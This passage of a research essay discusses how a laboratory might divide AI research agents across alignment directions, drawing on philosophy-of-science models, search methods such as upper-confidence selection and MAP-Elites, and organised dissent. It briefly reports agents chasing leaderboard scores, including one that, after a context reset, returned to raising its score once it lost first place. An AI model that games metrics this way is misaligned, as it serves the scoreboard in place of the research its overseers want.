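With diminishing returns, the laboratory doesn't need very accurate probabilities. An even division of agents succeeds 81.1% of the time whichever direction is right, only 1.5 percentage points below the best division. All ten agents should work on A only if the probability that A is right exceeds about 95%.

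If a direction needs at least eight agents, a laboratory with ten can staff only one, so all ten should work on A. Errors in the estimated probabilities then do far more damage, because no agents are working on the other direction. With sixteen agents, the laboratory could staff both. Putting eight on each would succeed 93% of the time, compared with 70% for putting all sixteen on A.

Kitcher gets a similar result from a return function that rises slowly at first, speeds up once enough people have joined and then levels off. The community should divide if fewer than half its members are enough to get everything a method can yield, and concentrate if a single method could make use of them all. Returns probably follow this curve for directions that need a new tool or dataset before the first useful experiment, but not for trying another loss function on an existing benchmark.

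### Prizes for being first

Human scientists who each pick the direction more likely to succeed will all pick A. Kitcher suggests that ambition can partly correct this. Suppose that solving the problem wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful direction is equally likely to win it. With all ten scientists on A, each has a 6.75% chance of the prize. Someone who moved to B alone would have an 8.5% chance, so one person moves. A second person who moved would lower their chance from 7.4% to 7.3%, so the rest stay.

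Under this rule, the ten scientists in the example split nine to one between the two methods and succeed 75.0% of the time, which achieves about half the possible improvement. Kitcher shows that ambitious scientists can come much closer to the best division when each method needs few people and the two are about equally promising.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains science's priority rule as a way of allocating resources among research programmes for the greatest benefit to society. Under this rule, the first scientists to make a discovery get the credit, and their rivals get little or none, however close they were. This incentive works best when a second discovery of the same thing is worth little.

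That condition often fails in alignment, because a second team that confirms a safety result by a different method adds valuable evidence. Felipe Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the case for the priority rule assumes that findings replicate, while the rule discourages people from checking whether they do.

A leaderboard may give agents even less reason to spread out across research directions. A chemist gains nothing by rediscovering a known structure, but an agent can take first place by copying the leading method's code and improving it slightly. But a laboratory doesn't have to rely on incentives. It has nearly as much control over its agents as the "philosopher-monarch" Kitcher imagines, who assigns every scientist to a theory.

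It can also move agents in groups. When a direction needs many people, nobody gains by switching to it alone, so a community can stay stuck on the most popular direction. Kitcher points out that a laboratory director can make the switch worthwhile by moving a whole group. Assigning eight agents to a neglected direction for a fixed period would have the same effect.

### Searching an unknown landscape

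*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who have to find out how promising each method is, which the scientists in Kitcher's model already know. In the project summary *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg writes that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models makes the models behave in qualitatively different ways.

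The simulated landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents one approach to a topic, defined by its question, instruments, analysis and background theory. A square's height represents the significance of what the approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Scientists called "controls" ignore the others and climb when they find rising ground. "Followers" move to the best nearby approach that someone has already tried, and "mavericks" prefer approaches that nobody has tried.

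In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, 400 followers explored only 17% of the significant approaches, while 400 mavericks explored 90%. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the share the followers explored from 17% to 28%, partly because the mavericks' trails led followers to better approaches. Weisberg and Muldoon favour many followers and a few mavericks, on the assumption that mavericks cost more because they can't borrow as much equipment or background research.

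*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) traced much of the apparent benefit of diversity to programming errors in two of the three strategies. Under the published rule, controls should cross flat ground in a straight line, but in the program they stood still 98% of the time. Alexander and colleagues then tested two simpler strategies that also ignore other scientists. The table combines both papers' results for groups of ten.

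| Strategy | Groups that found both peaks | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, as programmed | 95% | 6,075 |
| Followers | 0% | – |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 |
| Walking in a straight line | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Walking at random | 98.9% | 249 |

Unlike the controls, the random walkers could see which way was uphill once they reached a hill. Mavericks were still the fastest, but random walkers found both peaks about 24 times as fast as controls while ignoring one another, so working alone wasn't what made the controls so slow.

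Alexander and colleagues also studied more rugged landscapes, where learning from others helped only in particular circumstances. They argue that the value of dividing labour depends on features of the landscape that scientists may be unable to know. This matters more to a laboratory than the programming errors, which someone can fix.

*The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) attributes the suggestion that all scientists should be mavericks to implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's alternative model, a mixture of scientists who explore and scientists who follow is beneficial. However, an earlier draft by Thoma found no benefit when scientists could move only to neighbouring approaches, the only kind of movement Weisberg and Muldoon studied.

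AI agents might be able to move to research directions further from their current work than people can, since a model can often write code for an unfamiliar technique within hours. But the agents in Anthropic's August study had this ability and still mostly refined a few techniques.

### Portfolio arguments for alignment

Anthropic made an early case for spreading alignment research across several directions in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It didn't know whether alignment was easy enough that existing techniques would nearly suffice, hard but solvable with a great deal of work, or practically impossible, so it proposed a portfolio of research to cover all three scenarios. In the last scenario, the most useful research would produce evidence that persuades others of the danger.

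The value of research here depends on which scenario is true, whereas in Kitcher's problem both methods aim at the same answer and success is worth the same either way. Suppose the easy scenario has a 60% chance, but research would add only 5 units of value there because existing techniques already work. A harder scenario has a 30% chance, and research would add 50 units. The expected values are 3 and 15, so most of the effort should go to the less likely scenario.

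Adam Shimi argued in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that the field needed many more approaches to conceptual research. He thought the available mentorship steered newcomers towards a few existing directions, so he started an incubator, Refine, to help people develop their own. This addresses a problem that Kitcher's model leaves out, since the model only divides effort between two known directions, A and B, and the right direction may be neither.

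Laboratories have also encouraged outsiders to work on neglected directions. Anthropic asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems they considered important, then published a list that ranges from evaluating models to monitoring their internal activations. The team wants progress on many of these directions but says it lacks the capacity to pursue them itself. Such a list can lead other groups to study a wider range of problems, although every item on it comes from one team.

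David Demitri Africa argues that as AI makes execution cheaper, funders should stop paying for implementation capacity and invest heavily in researchers who have good taste and can set directions. That requires funders to recognise good taste, which is difficult. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers rated AI-written research proposals. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when only strongly confident judgements were counted. If experts disagree this much, backing several of them is safer than looking for the one with the best taste.

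### Will easy work crowd out the rest?

Cotton-Barratt divides the alignment work that AI might automate into three types:

- Empirical research: designing and running experiments, given some notion of what alignment means.
- Conceptual research: improving that notion, including deciding how to measure it.
- Direct work: making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising its training.

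He sees little reason to speed up empirical research, since he expects agents to become good at it anyway. For conceptual research, he suggests collecting training data and building benchmarks, although he warns that this could also contribute to dangerous technologies.

A laboratory risks favoring whatever work its agents already do well. If it judges progress by the number of completed experiments, empirical work will look most productive even when the experiments rely on a poor metric. Wen and colleagues hope for the opposite effect. They argue that well-specified problems take researchers' time away from "vaguer, riskier bets", and that agents can free up this time.

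Which effect is stronger will depend largely on how much checking the agents' work needs. Suppose a team has 100 researcher-hours a week and spends half of them on experiments and half on conceptual work. Agents then take over the experiments and work 1,000 hours a week. If each agent-hour needs two minutes of human checking, the researchers have 67 hours left for conceptual work. If it needs five minutes, they have 17, fewer than the 50 they had before.

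Carlsmith's plan to start with easily checked research could justify spending a long period mostly on experiments, provided those experiments help people judge conceptual work. It doesn't justify another thousand attempts to lower a sycophantic model's flip rate.

### The case for concentration

A short deadline favours the more likely direction. Suppose the ten agents in the example have only a quarter of the time, so that n agents working on the right direction solve it with probability 1 − exp(−n/12). Putting all ten on A now succeeds 39.6% of the time, compared with 36.0% for six on A and four on B, because even the tenth agent adds more to the chance of success on A than it would on B.

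Using four times as many agents would restore the original calculation only if they could do in parallel what fewer agents do in sequence. Jaffe and Sherburn point out in *TasteVal* that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. A laboratory with many agents but little time may therefore still have to choose among research directions.

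A shortage of reviewers also favours concentration, because somebody has to learn each new direction well enough to judge it. Suppose this uses the equivalent of two of the ten agents for every direction the laboratory opens. Working on A alone leaves eight agents and a 65.1% chance of success. Opening both directions leaves six, and the best division of those six gives 66.1%, so the advantage of dividing almost disappears. If each direction uses the equivalent of three agents, working on A alone gives a 63.2% chance of success, compared with 52.8% for opening both.

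The remaining argument is that agents may have good enough judgement to pick the right direction. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score, and its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Frontier models' efficiency with computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These results are good evidence for letting agents choose experiments within a direction.

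*TasteVal* is weaker evidence for letting agents choose the direction, because it fixes the problem in advance and its tasks come with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts had seen the metric. Still, a drop is what one would expect if agents rely on a score to guide them.

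The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, a habit that could lead agents to drop a good idea. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored single-run improvements smaller than that variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the agents' final submissions. Neither these nor the human submissions contained a component new to the literature, so this result doesn't show that people would have searched more widely. Of the human submissions, 72% combined published components and only 8% changed the structure of one.

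*TASTE* tests the choice between research proposals more directly. For the main test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of these pairs, and most models did little better than chance. The margin of error was about ten points, so the ranking of models is uncertain. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions, a comparison closer to choosing a research direction.

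Even with human-level agreement, some effort should go to a second direction. Suppose, generously, that agreeing with researchers 77% of the time meant picking the right direction 77% of the time. With the diminishing returns in the first example, seven of ten agents should then work on the preferred direction and three on the other. At 60%, the split should be six to four.

### Many agents, one bet

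Cheap agents strengthen the case for spreading effort across several directions. At *TasteVal*'s prices, one human expert's run costs as much as 32 runs by Opus 5.5. Extra runs soon add little to the favoured direction, but they can give a neglected one the minimum effort it needs. A laboratory's good reason to concentrate when it can afford ten agents may therefore disappear when it can afford sixteen.

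But the extra agents help only if some directions can succeed where the others fail. Suppose A and B share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and that a third direction, C, is right in exactly that case. The probability of being right is now 56% for A, 24% for B and 20% for C.

| Agents on A, B and C | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 6, 4 and 0 | 66.1% |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 70.3% |
| 16, 14 and 0 | 79.5% |
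| 12, 9 and 9 | 96.8% |

Opening C adds about four percentage points to the chance of finding an answer with ten agents, and about seventeen with thirty. Without C, even a million agents couldn't raise that chance above 80%, however evenly the laboratory divided them between A and B. This is the problem of correlated evidence again, but here it limits the chance of finding an answer rather than the confidence the answer deserves.

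The nine directions in Anthropic's April study tried different ways to raise the performance gap recovered, but they were far less independent as attempts to learn how people could supervise a much stronger AI system. All nine used the same weak teacher, strong student and score, so a flaw in any of these could have misled every agent.

Research teams that share an adviser can also end up pursuing the same direction. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated research teams whose projects consist of many yes-or-no decisions, where the value of each decision can depend on others. For example, new data and a new training method might each lower a score from 0.6 to 0.4 when adopted alone, but raise it to 0.9 together. A team that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will never find the better combination.

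In the simulation, an AI system advised teams on the computational part of their projects. Giving every team the same advice helped only when that part was largely separate from the rest of the project and teams used the system in moderation. Otherwise, the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only under similar conditions. Tailoring the advice to each team's other decisions helped under a much wider range of conditions.

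These results come from a model whose advisers are much simpler than research agents, but they suggest that assigning nine directions and then giving every agent the same literature survey could undo some of the benefit. Fazelpour and colleagues use Messeri and Crockett's term "illusion of exploratory breadth" to describe a community that believes it is searching everywhere while it converges on hypotheses that suit its tools.

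Before it assigns any agents, a laboratory can check whether its research directions could fail for the same reason. For every pair of directions, it can ask what single discovery would make both fail, such as a flaw in the metric or a difference between small and large models. If one discovery would make eight of its nine directions fail, moving agents among those eight will do little to reduce that risk, so the next agents should go to the ninth.

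## Which search methods return to abandoned ideas?

A laboratory that divides its agents among several directions still has to decide when to retry a failed idea. Search algorithms can make that decision automatically. Some favour ideas that have had few trials or keep the best idea of each kind, while others send the agent back to an earlier point or restart it. These methods often widen a search, but few experiments show that they improve its results. In the largest comparison, no algorithm reliably beat one that always worked on the best attempt so far.

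### How often agents go back

*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and two AI agents worked on seven Kaggle competitions. It counted a return when a new version of the code resembled an older version more than it resembled the previous one, with different code in between. Top human competitors returned 9% of the times they could have, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. OpenAI's Codex returned once in all its runs, and the tree-search agent MLEvolve never did.

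MLEvolve's count of zero returns partly reflects how the researchers counted. Its versions form a tree, and they treated each path through the tree as a separate history, so going back to an old version and developing it differently would have started a new path instead of counting as a return. Codex's figure is more informative, although Codex ran on a small model for twelve hours and the people worked for weeks. Codex often recovered from a drop in score by tuning its current approach, but it kept no searchable record of earlier branches.

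A planning prompt raised Codex's scores in five of the seven competitions. Prompting on the same schedule without the planning advice brought no gain, so the advice itself must have helped. But the advice covered things like validation and repeated tuning, so this experiment doesn't show whether instructions can get an agent to return to abandoned ideas.

### Upper-confidence selection

The classic rule for returning to neglected options treats each idea as a slot machine with an unknown average payout. It gives every idea the value

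average score + √(2 ln t / n)

where t counts all trials so far, n counts the trials of this idea, and scores run from 0 to 1. The search then tries the idea with the highest value. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as an idea gets more trials and slowly grows while the idea waits. The rule therefore never drops an idea for good.

Suppose agents have run 100 trials. The leading idea has had 60 of them and averages 0.6, so its value is 0.99. A neglected idea has had two trials and averages 0.3, but its value is 2.45, so the agents return to it. If it keeps averaging 0.3, and we ignore the other ideas, it will get 18 more trials before the leader gets another. At half an hour of training each, the agents will spend nine hours on an idea that may be bad.

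This rule suits research poorly because an idea, unlike a slot machine's average payout, changes as agents develop it. Two poor scores for a crude first version are therefore weak evidence about the tenth version. If both trials failed because of the same bug, an unchanged third trial will fail too. A laboratory also usually wants the best result an idea can produce, whereas the rule uses the average.

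The rule also applies only to ideas already on the list. Agents trying to reduce sycophancy would eventually return to every training method they had listed, but they would never test whether the model was sycophantic because it was unsure of its answers unless someone had added that explanation.

AI research systems therefore apply the rule to a growing tree of attempts. Each new program branches from the one it modified, and the search estimates a program's value partly from its descendants. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other search methods by adding one component at a time to a simple baseline that always modified the best program so far. The study compared 30 search recipes on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs.

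Among the tree-search recipes, adding upper-confidence selection brought the largest gains, especially on the Heilbronn triangle, a geometry problem. Later additions sometimes reversed those gains. The strongest recipe overall was a simpler one that worked on the best program 80% of the time and on a random past program the other 20%. Gupta and colleagues estimated a 91% chance that it beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 combinations of model and problem. But this advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for comparing 30 recipes, one of which may look good by luck. Each recipe had only five runs per combination, so the study could have missed a modest real benefit.

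### Keeping the best of every kind

Quality-diversity search protects weaker ideas by letting them compete only with similar ones. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) describes the best-known version, MAP-Elites, which divides possible solutions into categories and stores the best one found in each. The search picks a stored solution, changes it, scores the result and works out its category. It stores the new solution if that category is empty or if the new solution scores higher than the one already there.

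For sycophancy, each category might combine a suspected cause with a type of remedy. Retraining on better ratings might be the best method in one category, with a flip rate of 10%, and the answer-first procedure the best in another, with 25%. The search would keep building on both, whereas agents following a leaderboard would probably drop the answer-first procedure.

This protection uses up trials. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which introduced MAP-Elites, reports that the algorithm spreads its effort over so many categories that one run often misses a good solution another run finds. A team with 160 trials and a ten-by-ten grid of categories would average 1.6 trials per category.

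Google DeepMind (2025) announced the best-known system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models write programs, automatic evaluators score them, and an evolutionary process builds on the most promising. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers mentioned MAP-Elites only briefly as an inspiration, so most of what outsiders know about how such systems work comes from OpenEvolve, an open-source version. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) explains that the customer supplies a starting algorithm and the goals. The system therefore searches for answers to the customer's question, however varied its archive is.

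The categories also have to separate ideas that differ. *RankEvolve* (2026) sorts programs by code length and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) uses similar measures. A model could fill a new category in such an archive by renaming variables and adding comments, while a one-line change to the training objective might stay in the old category.

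*LEVI* (2026) tested the choice of categories by replacing its own with weaker ones. With the weaker categories, 77% of the stored programs on a scheduling task fell into two families, while the original categories spread programs across four. The best score also fell slightly, from 50.4 to 49.3. Better categories seem to have improved both variety and results, but this comparison covers one task and three runs per version.

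### Separate populations

Evolutionary systems often divide their programs among several populations, called islands, so that an early leader can't take over all of them at once. This resembles the limited communication in Zollman's model. In RankEvolve, each island has its own MAP-Elites archive, and a new program stays on its parent's island. At fixed intervals, the best programs on each island move to neighbouring islands.

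The islands may be isolated only briefly. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) used five islands with an exchange every ten rounds in one set of experiments. If five islands form a ring, a leading program can reach all of them after two exchanges. Longer intervals between exchanges would protect unusual ideas better, but real improvements would take longer to spread.

Islands can also have different roles. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026), which tackles a problem from quantum computing, uses three islands. Programs on the first always start from the original problem, while programs on the other two start partway through earlier solutions or close to the end of strong ones. The first island ensures that later programs don't all inherit the same early steps. The system also picks a program less often the more offspring it has, which works much like the upper-confidence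 bonus.

Gupta and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence about islands, and it is discouraging. They added MAP-Elites and then islands to simpler recipes, and the complete OpenEvolve recipes ranked last. These recipes had about a 3% chance of beating the baseline on a majority of the combinations. Islands may not be the main cause, since these recipes also made fewer attempts per round and showed the model extra examples. The budget may also have been too small, since the largest model had only 160 outputs per run and five islands would have had 32 each.

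*Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) tested EvoDiverse, a method that deliberately seeks varied hypotheses. EvoDiverse found equations that fitted scientific data with lower error than two other methods based on language models. The experiment compared complete methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from diversity.

### Backtracking and what to remember

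In tree search, an agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier attempt and develop it in another way. Greedy search usually continues from the best-scoring attempt, while Monte Carlo tree search also tries less-explored branches, often using an upper-confidence rule. Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested both types on MLE-bench. Agents with similar first drafts won fewer medals under each, so being able to return to other branches evidently didn't make up for the similarity between them.

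An agent that returns to an earlier state also needs some record of what it tried. In *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), the agent goes back but keeps the lessons of the branch it abandoned. *PACEvolve* (2026) instead removes the failed branch from the agent's context so that it no longer influences new proposals, and reports that this prevented any run from staying stuck until the end.

A wrong lesson from one faulty run can make an agent abandon a method permanently, but an agent that forgets everything may repeat itself. *Organon* (2026) describes a programming-contest task on which separate lines of work kept producing the same edits. The system first showed each worker the edits already tried on its parent program, then those tried on all its ancestors, and finally those from the whole run.

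A good record would keep the result and settings separate from the conclusion. For example, the entry "Preference optimisation at this learning rate scored 0.2 in one run" prevents pointless repetition without ruling out the method.

### Starting with a fresh context

An agent can also start again with an empty context and read about earlier work only when it needs to. In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), an agent ends its session when it gets stuck or when rereading its history takes too much compute. A new agent takes over with access to a database of every past idea, program and score. It can look up the best program for each idea to reproduce MAP-Elites, or the number of visits and the scores along each branch to run tree search. It can also choose another strategy.

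AgentDiscover beat earlier systems on tasks in mathematics, biology, algorithm design and writing fast code for processors. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also studied the resets separately and report that resets reduced costs and helped agents find new ideas. But a new copy of the same model has the same preferences, and old scores can still influence it. At Arcadia Impact, an agent that had restarted with an empty context went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place.

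How agents look up old work may matter too. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that a new agent needed fewer model calls to read past attempts from their database than from ordinary files. Wen and colleagues had the opposite experience while developing Anthropic's April study. Their agents did best with a local copy of every finding, where they came across relevant findings they would not have known to search for. They did worse when they had to query a database, because the agents tended to search by keyword. The two databases worked differently, so both results may be right. But browsing has an advantage for reopening a forgotten idea, since an agent can't search for an idea that hasn't occurred to it.

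*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) preserves the agent's session and prompts the agent to reconsider its direction after several rounds without improvement. A single CORAL agent outscored three evolutionary systems on all 11 tasks in mathematics and computer systems. It typically needed 5 to 20 evaluations, compared with 60 to 100 for the others. CORAL also let the agent decide what to read, what to test and when to submit, so this comparison can't show how much the prompt to reconsider contributed.

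### Evolutionary search or diagnosis from logs

Wen and colleagues object that evolutionary search judges an idea by its score alone. It can maintain variety by giving extra weight to neglected directions with low scores, but the scores don't show why an idea failed. Suppose training breaks down because the gradients, which determine how far each step changes the model, become far too large. An evolutionary search might abandon the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training logs could spot the problem, change the settings and rerun the experiment.

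This is a strong objection to discarding ideas after one bad score. It also applies to upper-confidence selection, which would give the idea another trial without necessarily fixing anything. Wen and colleagues based the objection on experience during development and did not confirm it at full scale.

The argument depends on agents using the logs well. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents running on older models often gathered a result and then ignored it. *The Little Scientist* (2026) raises a further doubt. Its agent followed an imposed scientific method while developing an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in DNA. The algorithm scored 0.842 on one benchmark, compared with 0.803 for an established one. But single requests to the same model, without hypotheses or memory, improved at a similar rate and reached the same ceiling, and the version with the least procedure did best.

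That experiment tested a required routine, whereas Wen and colleagues want agents to decide for themselves when to investigate. Both studies found that agents did worse when they had to follow an imposed procedure. Neither measured how often agents that read their logs return to good ideas they had abandoned. A laboratory could measure this by planting bugs in experiments on methods known to work, then counting how many of those methods the agents recover with and without access to the logs.

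Researchers can also combine evolutionary search with diagnosis. The tree-search agents in Audran-Reiss and colleagues' study debugged a failed program in a separate step before judging it. An archive could keep a weak idea available while an agent finds out whether the idea or the experiment was at fault.

### Asking agents to name shared assumptions

All these methods choose among ideas that agents have already had. Station, a research environment for groups of AI agents, is also designed to make agents question what those ideas have in common. Du and Chung tested it in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026). In their study, six agents running on models from three companies chose their own directions, ran experiments and published papers for one another.

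Every 50 rounds, each established agent had to review its work from the viewpoint of an outside expert, using a prompt drawn at random from a set of 11. One of the prompts asked for up to three technical assumptions that "everyone is relying on without questioning" and for ways to depart from them. The agent then had to try to challenge at least one assumption with an experiment.

Du and Chung tested Station on the research questions of three recent papers without showing agents the answers. Station rediscovered 62.7% of the papers' main findings, compared with 15.4% for a multi-agent version of Codex and at most 20.6% for AI Scientist-v2, which uses tree search. On one task, records from Codex and AI Scientist-v2 suggested that a poor early choice of what to measure had held back both systems' later work.

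Du and Chung tested the additions to Station by removing both the reviews and the Supervisor, an agent that made the others keep to a chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. They did this on one task, where the share of rediscovered findings fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The two additions together improved results, but we can't tell from this experiment how much the prompt about assumptions contributed. If the system drew all 11 prompts equally often, only about eight of the 92 reviews on this task would have used that prompt. After 71.7% of the reviews, agents went deeper into their existing direction or checked it further.

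Most of the benefit may have come from persistence. The Supervisor rejected almost all early requests to change direction. This can prevent agents from dropping a good idea too soon, but it can also keep them on a bad one. Station without either addition still did far better than AI Scientist-v2, whose best result on that task was 19.2%, so other features must explain most of its lead. The test is also poor at detecting when agents successfully break with shared assumptions, because they got credit only for findings that people had already published.

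Outsiders can't run even this kind of test on some leading systems. Du and Chung note that a 2026 extension of Google's AI co-scientist reportedly made an autonomous discovery but is closed-source, so independent researchers can't remove its parts to see which ones matter.

### Diversifying ideas before the experiments

A system can also spread out ideas before anyone tests them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, published such a method, DivAlign, in July. A model builds a profile of each researcher, proposes five directions and scores how well each one fits that researcher. The system then selects directions one at a time, each time choosing the available candidate with the highest value of

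fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already selected

A direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 would score 0.66. One with a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.30 would score 0.69, so the system would choose the second.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on profiles of 95 AI researchers. The penalty made the directions more varied, lowering the average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608. Average fit, as scored by a language model, fell only from 0.774 to 0.773. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the study doesn't show whether they would lead to better research.

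In a blind test, experienced researchers more often preferred DivAlign's sets of ideas to those from a simpler system. That system also used less detailed profiles and proposed only one idea per person, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

Xu and colleagues also tried judging fit by word overlap instead of by the model's scores. This produced the lowest average similarity across the whole set, which they attribute to differences in surface wording, but nearest neighbours were slightly more alike than under the full method. The novelty filter in Anthropic's August study had a related weakness, since its unusual winner on sycophancy did badly in the audit. A measure of variety is more convincing if a second measure agrees with it, and even more so if the ideas predict different experimental results.

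### Costs and failure modes

The table compares how researchers tested each method. Only some of the tests removed one component and left everything else unchanged.

| Method | Test | Effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-confidence selection | Gupta and colleagues added it to a simple search | Better results on some problems | Repeats a faulty experiment |
| Quality-diversity search | *LEVI* weakened the categories | More variety and a slightly better score on one task | Counts rewording as novelty |
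| Separate populations | Gupta and colleagues added them last | No consistent gain | Leaves too few trials for each population |
| Backtracking | *PACEvolve* examined stuck runs | Fewer runs stuck to the end | Repeats old work or keeps a wrong lesson |
| Fresh contexts | Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied resets separately | New ideas at lower cost | The new agent has the same habits |
| Station's reviews | Du and Chung removed them with the Supervisor | Better results on one task | Persistence may explain the gain |
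| DivAlign's penalty | Xu and colleagues set it to zero | More variety, with results untested | Ideas may fail in practice |

Exploring more widely can take many more evaluations. On a task that required faster code for a processor, one CORAL agent reached 1,350 cycles after 56 evaluations. Four agents working together reached 1,103 cycles, an 18% reduction, but needed 596 evaluations, more than ten times as many. In Station, agents had rediscovered 61.2% of the findings on average after 100 of the 300 rounds, and the remaining 200 rounds added only 1.5 percentage points.

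Dropping weak attempts can also be better than returning to them. Gupta and colleagues simulated a schedule that started 12 runs with various search recipes, then kept the best five after a quarter of the run, two at the halfway point and one after three quarters. This used as much computing as five complete runs and reached an average score of 85.75%, compared with 84.54% for five different recipes run to the end and 84.35% for the simple baseline.

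These cuts are riskier early in a run. After a tenth of a run, scores were only weakly to moderately correlated with final results, and for one combination of model and problem the correlation was zero. By the halfway point, the correlation exceeded 0.70 for 11 of the 12 combinations. These results come from mathematical problems with a reliable score. In sycophancy research, an early flip rate might predict the final flip rate just as well and still be a poor guide to which method makes a model less sycophantic.

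A lab can stop a run without losing the idea behind it by storing the code, settings and logs. Storage costs very little compared with running the experiments, and most of the later expense comes from having agents read the files. If someone finds a bug in the training code or replaces the flip rate with a better metric, agents can search the stored runs for those affected and test those ideas again.

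## Can organised dissent reopen a rejected hypothesis?

Stored runs help only if someone looks at them again. Organised dissent assigns a person or an agent to argue for an alternative or test it. It often improves decisions in human groups, although one procedure that intelligence agencies favour did not make analysts more accurate. In AI pipelines, critics have improved some answers and measurements, but studies from 2026 offer little evidence that critics make agents reconsider a premise.

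### Listing rivals and finding a test

In 1890 the geologist Thomas Chamberlin advised scientists to keep several explanations in mind at once, which he called the method of multiple working hypotheses. He worried that researchers with a single explanation grow attached to it and look mainly for facts that support it. John Platt turned this advice into a routine in *Strong Inference* (1964): list the rival hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. Platt credited the routine with the rapid progress of molecular biology, but he argued from examples and did not compare similar fields that worked differently.

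Take two of the explanations of sycophancy considered earlier: that human ratings taught the model to seek approval, and that it is unsure of its answer. More measurements of the ordinary flip rate can't separate them. When a user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney, the objection carries both a wish and some information, so both explanations predict that the model will often give in. A better experiment splits the wish from the information:

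| What the model receives after answering "Canberra" | If it seeks approval | If it is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| The user hopes the answer is Sydney but admits to knowing nothing about it | Often changes its answer | Rarely changes it |
| The user passes on a reference book's entry naming Sydney and shows no preference | Rarely changes its answer | Often changes it |

Suppose the approval explanation predicts that the model will change 35% of its answers in the first case, and the uncertainty explanation predicts 5%. If the model changes seven of 20 answers, the result favours the approval explanation by about 5,900 to 1, provided the questions are independent.

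That result would not rule out the third explanation, that the model is playing along. In the next round, the user could add that the answer is for an official form. A model that was only playing along should stop changing its answers.

The routine works less well when several causes act together. If the model often changed its answer in both cases, the researchers could exclude neither explanation and would have to estimate how much each contributes. The routine also compares only the explanations on the list.

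### Trials with intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies teach Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a formal procedure that CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed for comparing explanations. The analyst puts hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, then rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. After removing evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings and selects the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. One guide, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls this a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

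Ignoring the positive ratings can make a hypothesis lose despite strong support. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give the example of a hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, which loses to one with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1.

In one study, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, were taught analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it. Their estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the control group, a difference within the margin of error. Random guesses would have been off by 33 points. The ACH group was much better at judging which facts were useful, but this did not make their estimates more accurate. Their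 ratings of the facts had an average correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the control group.

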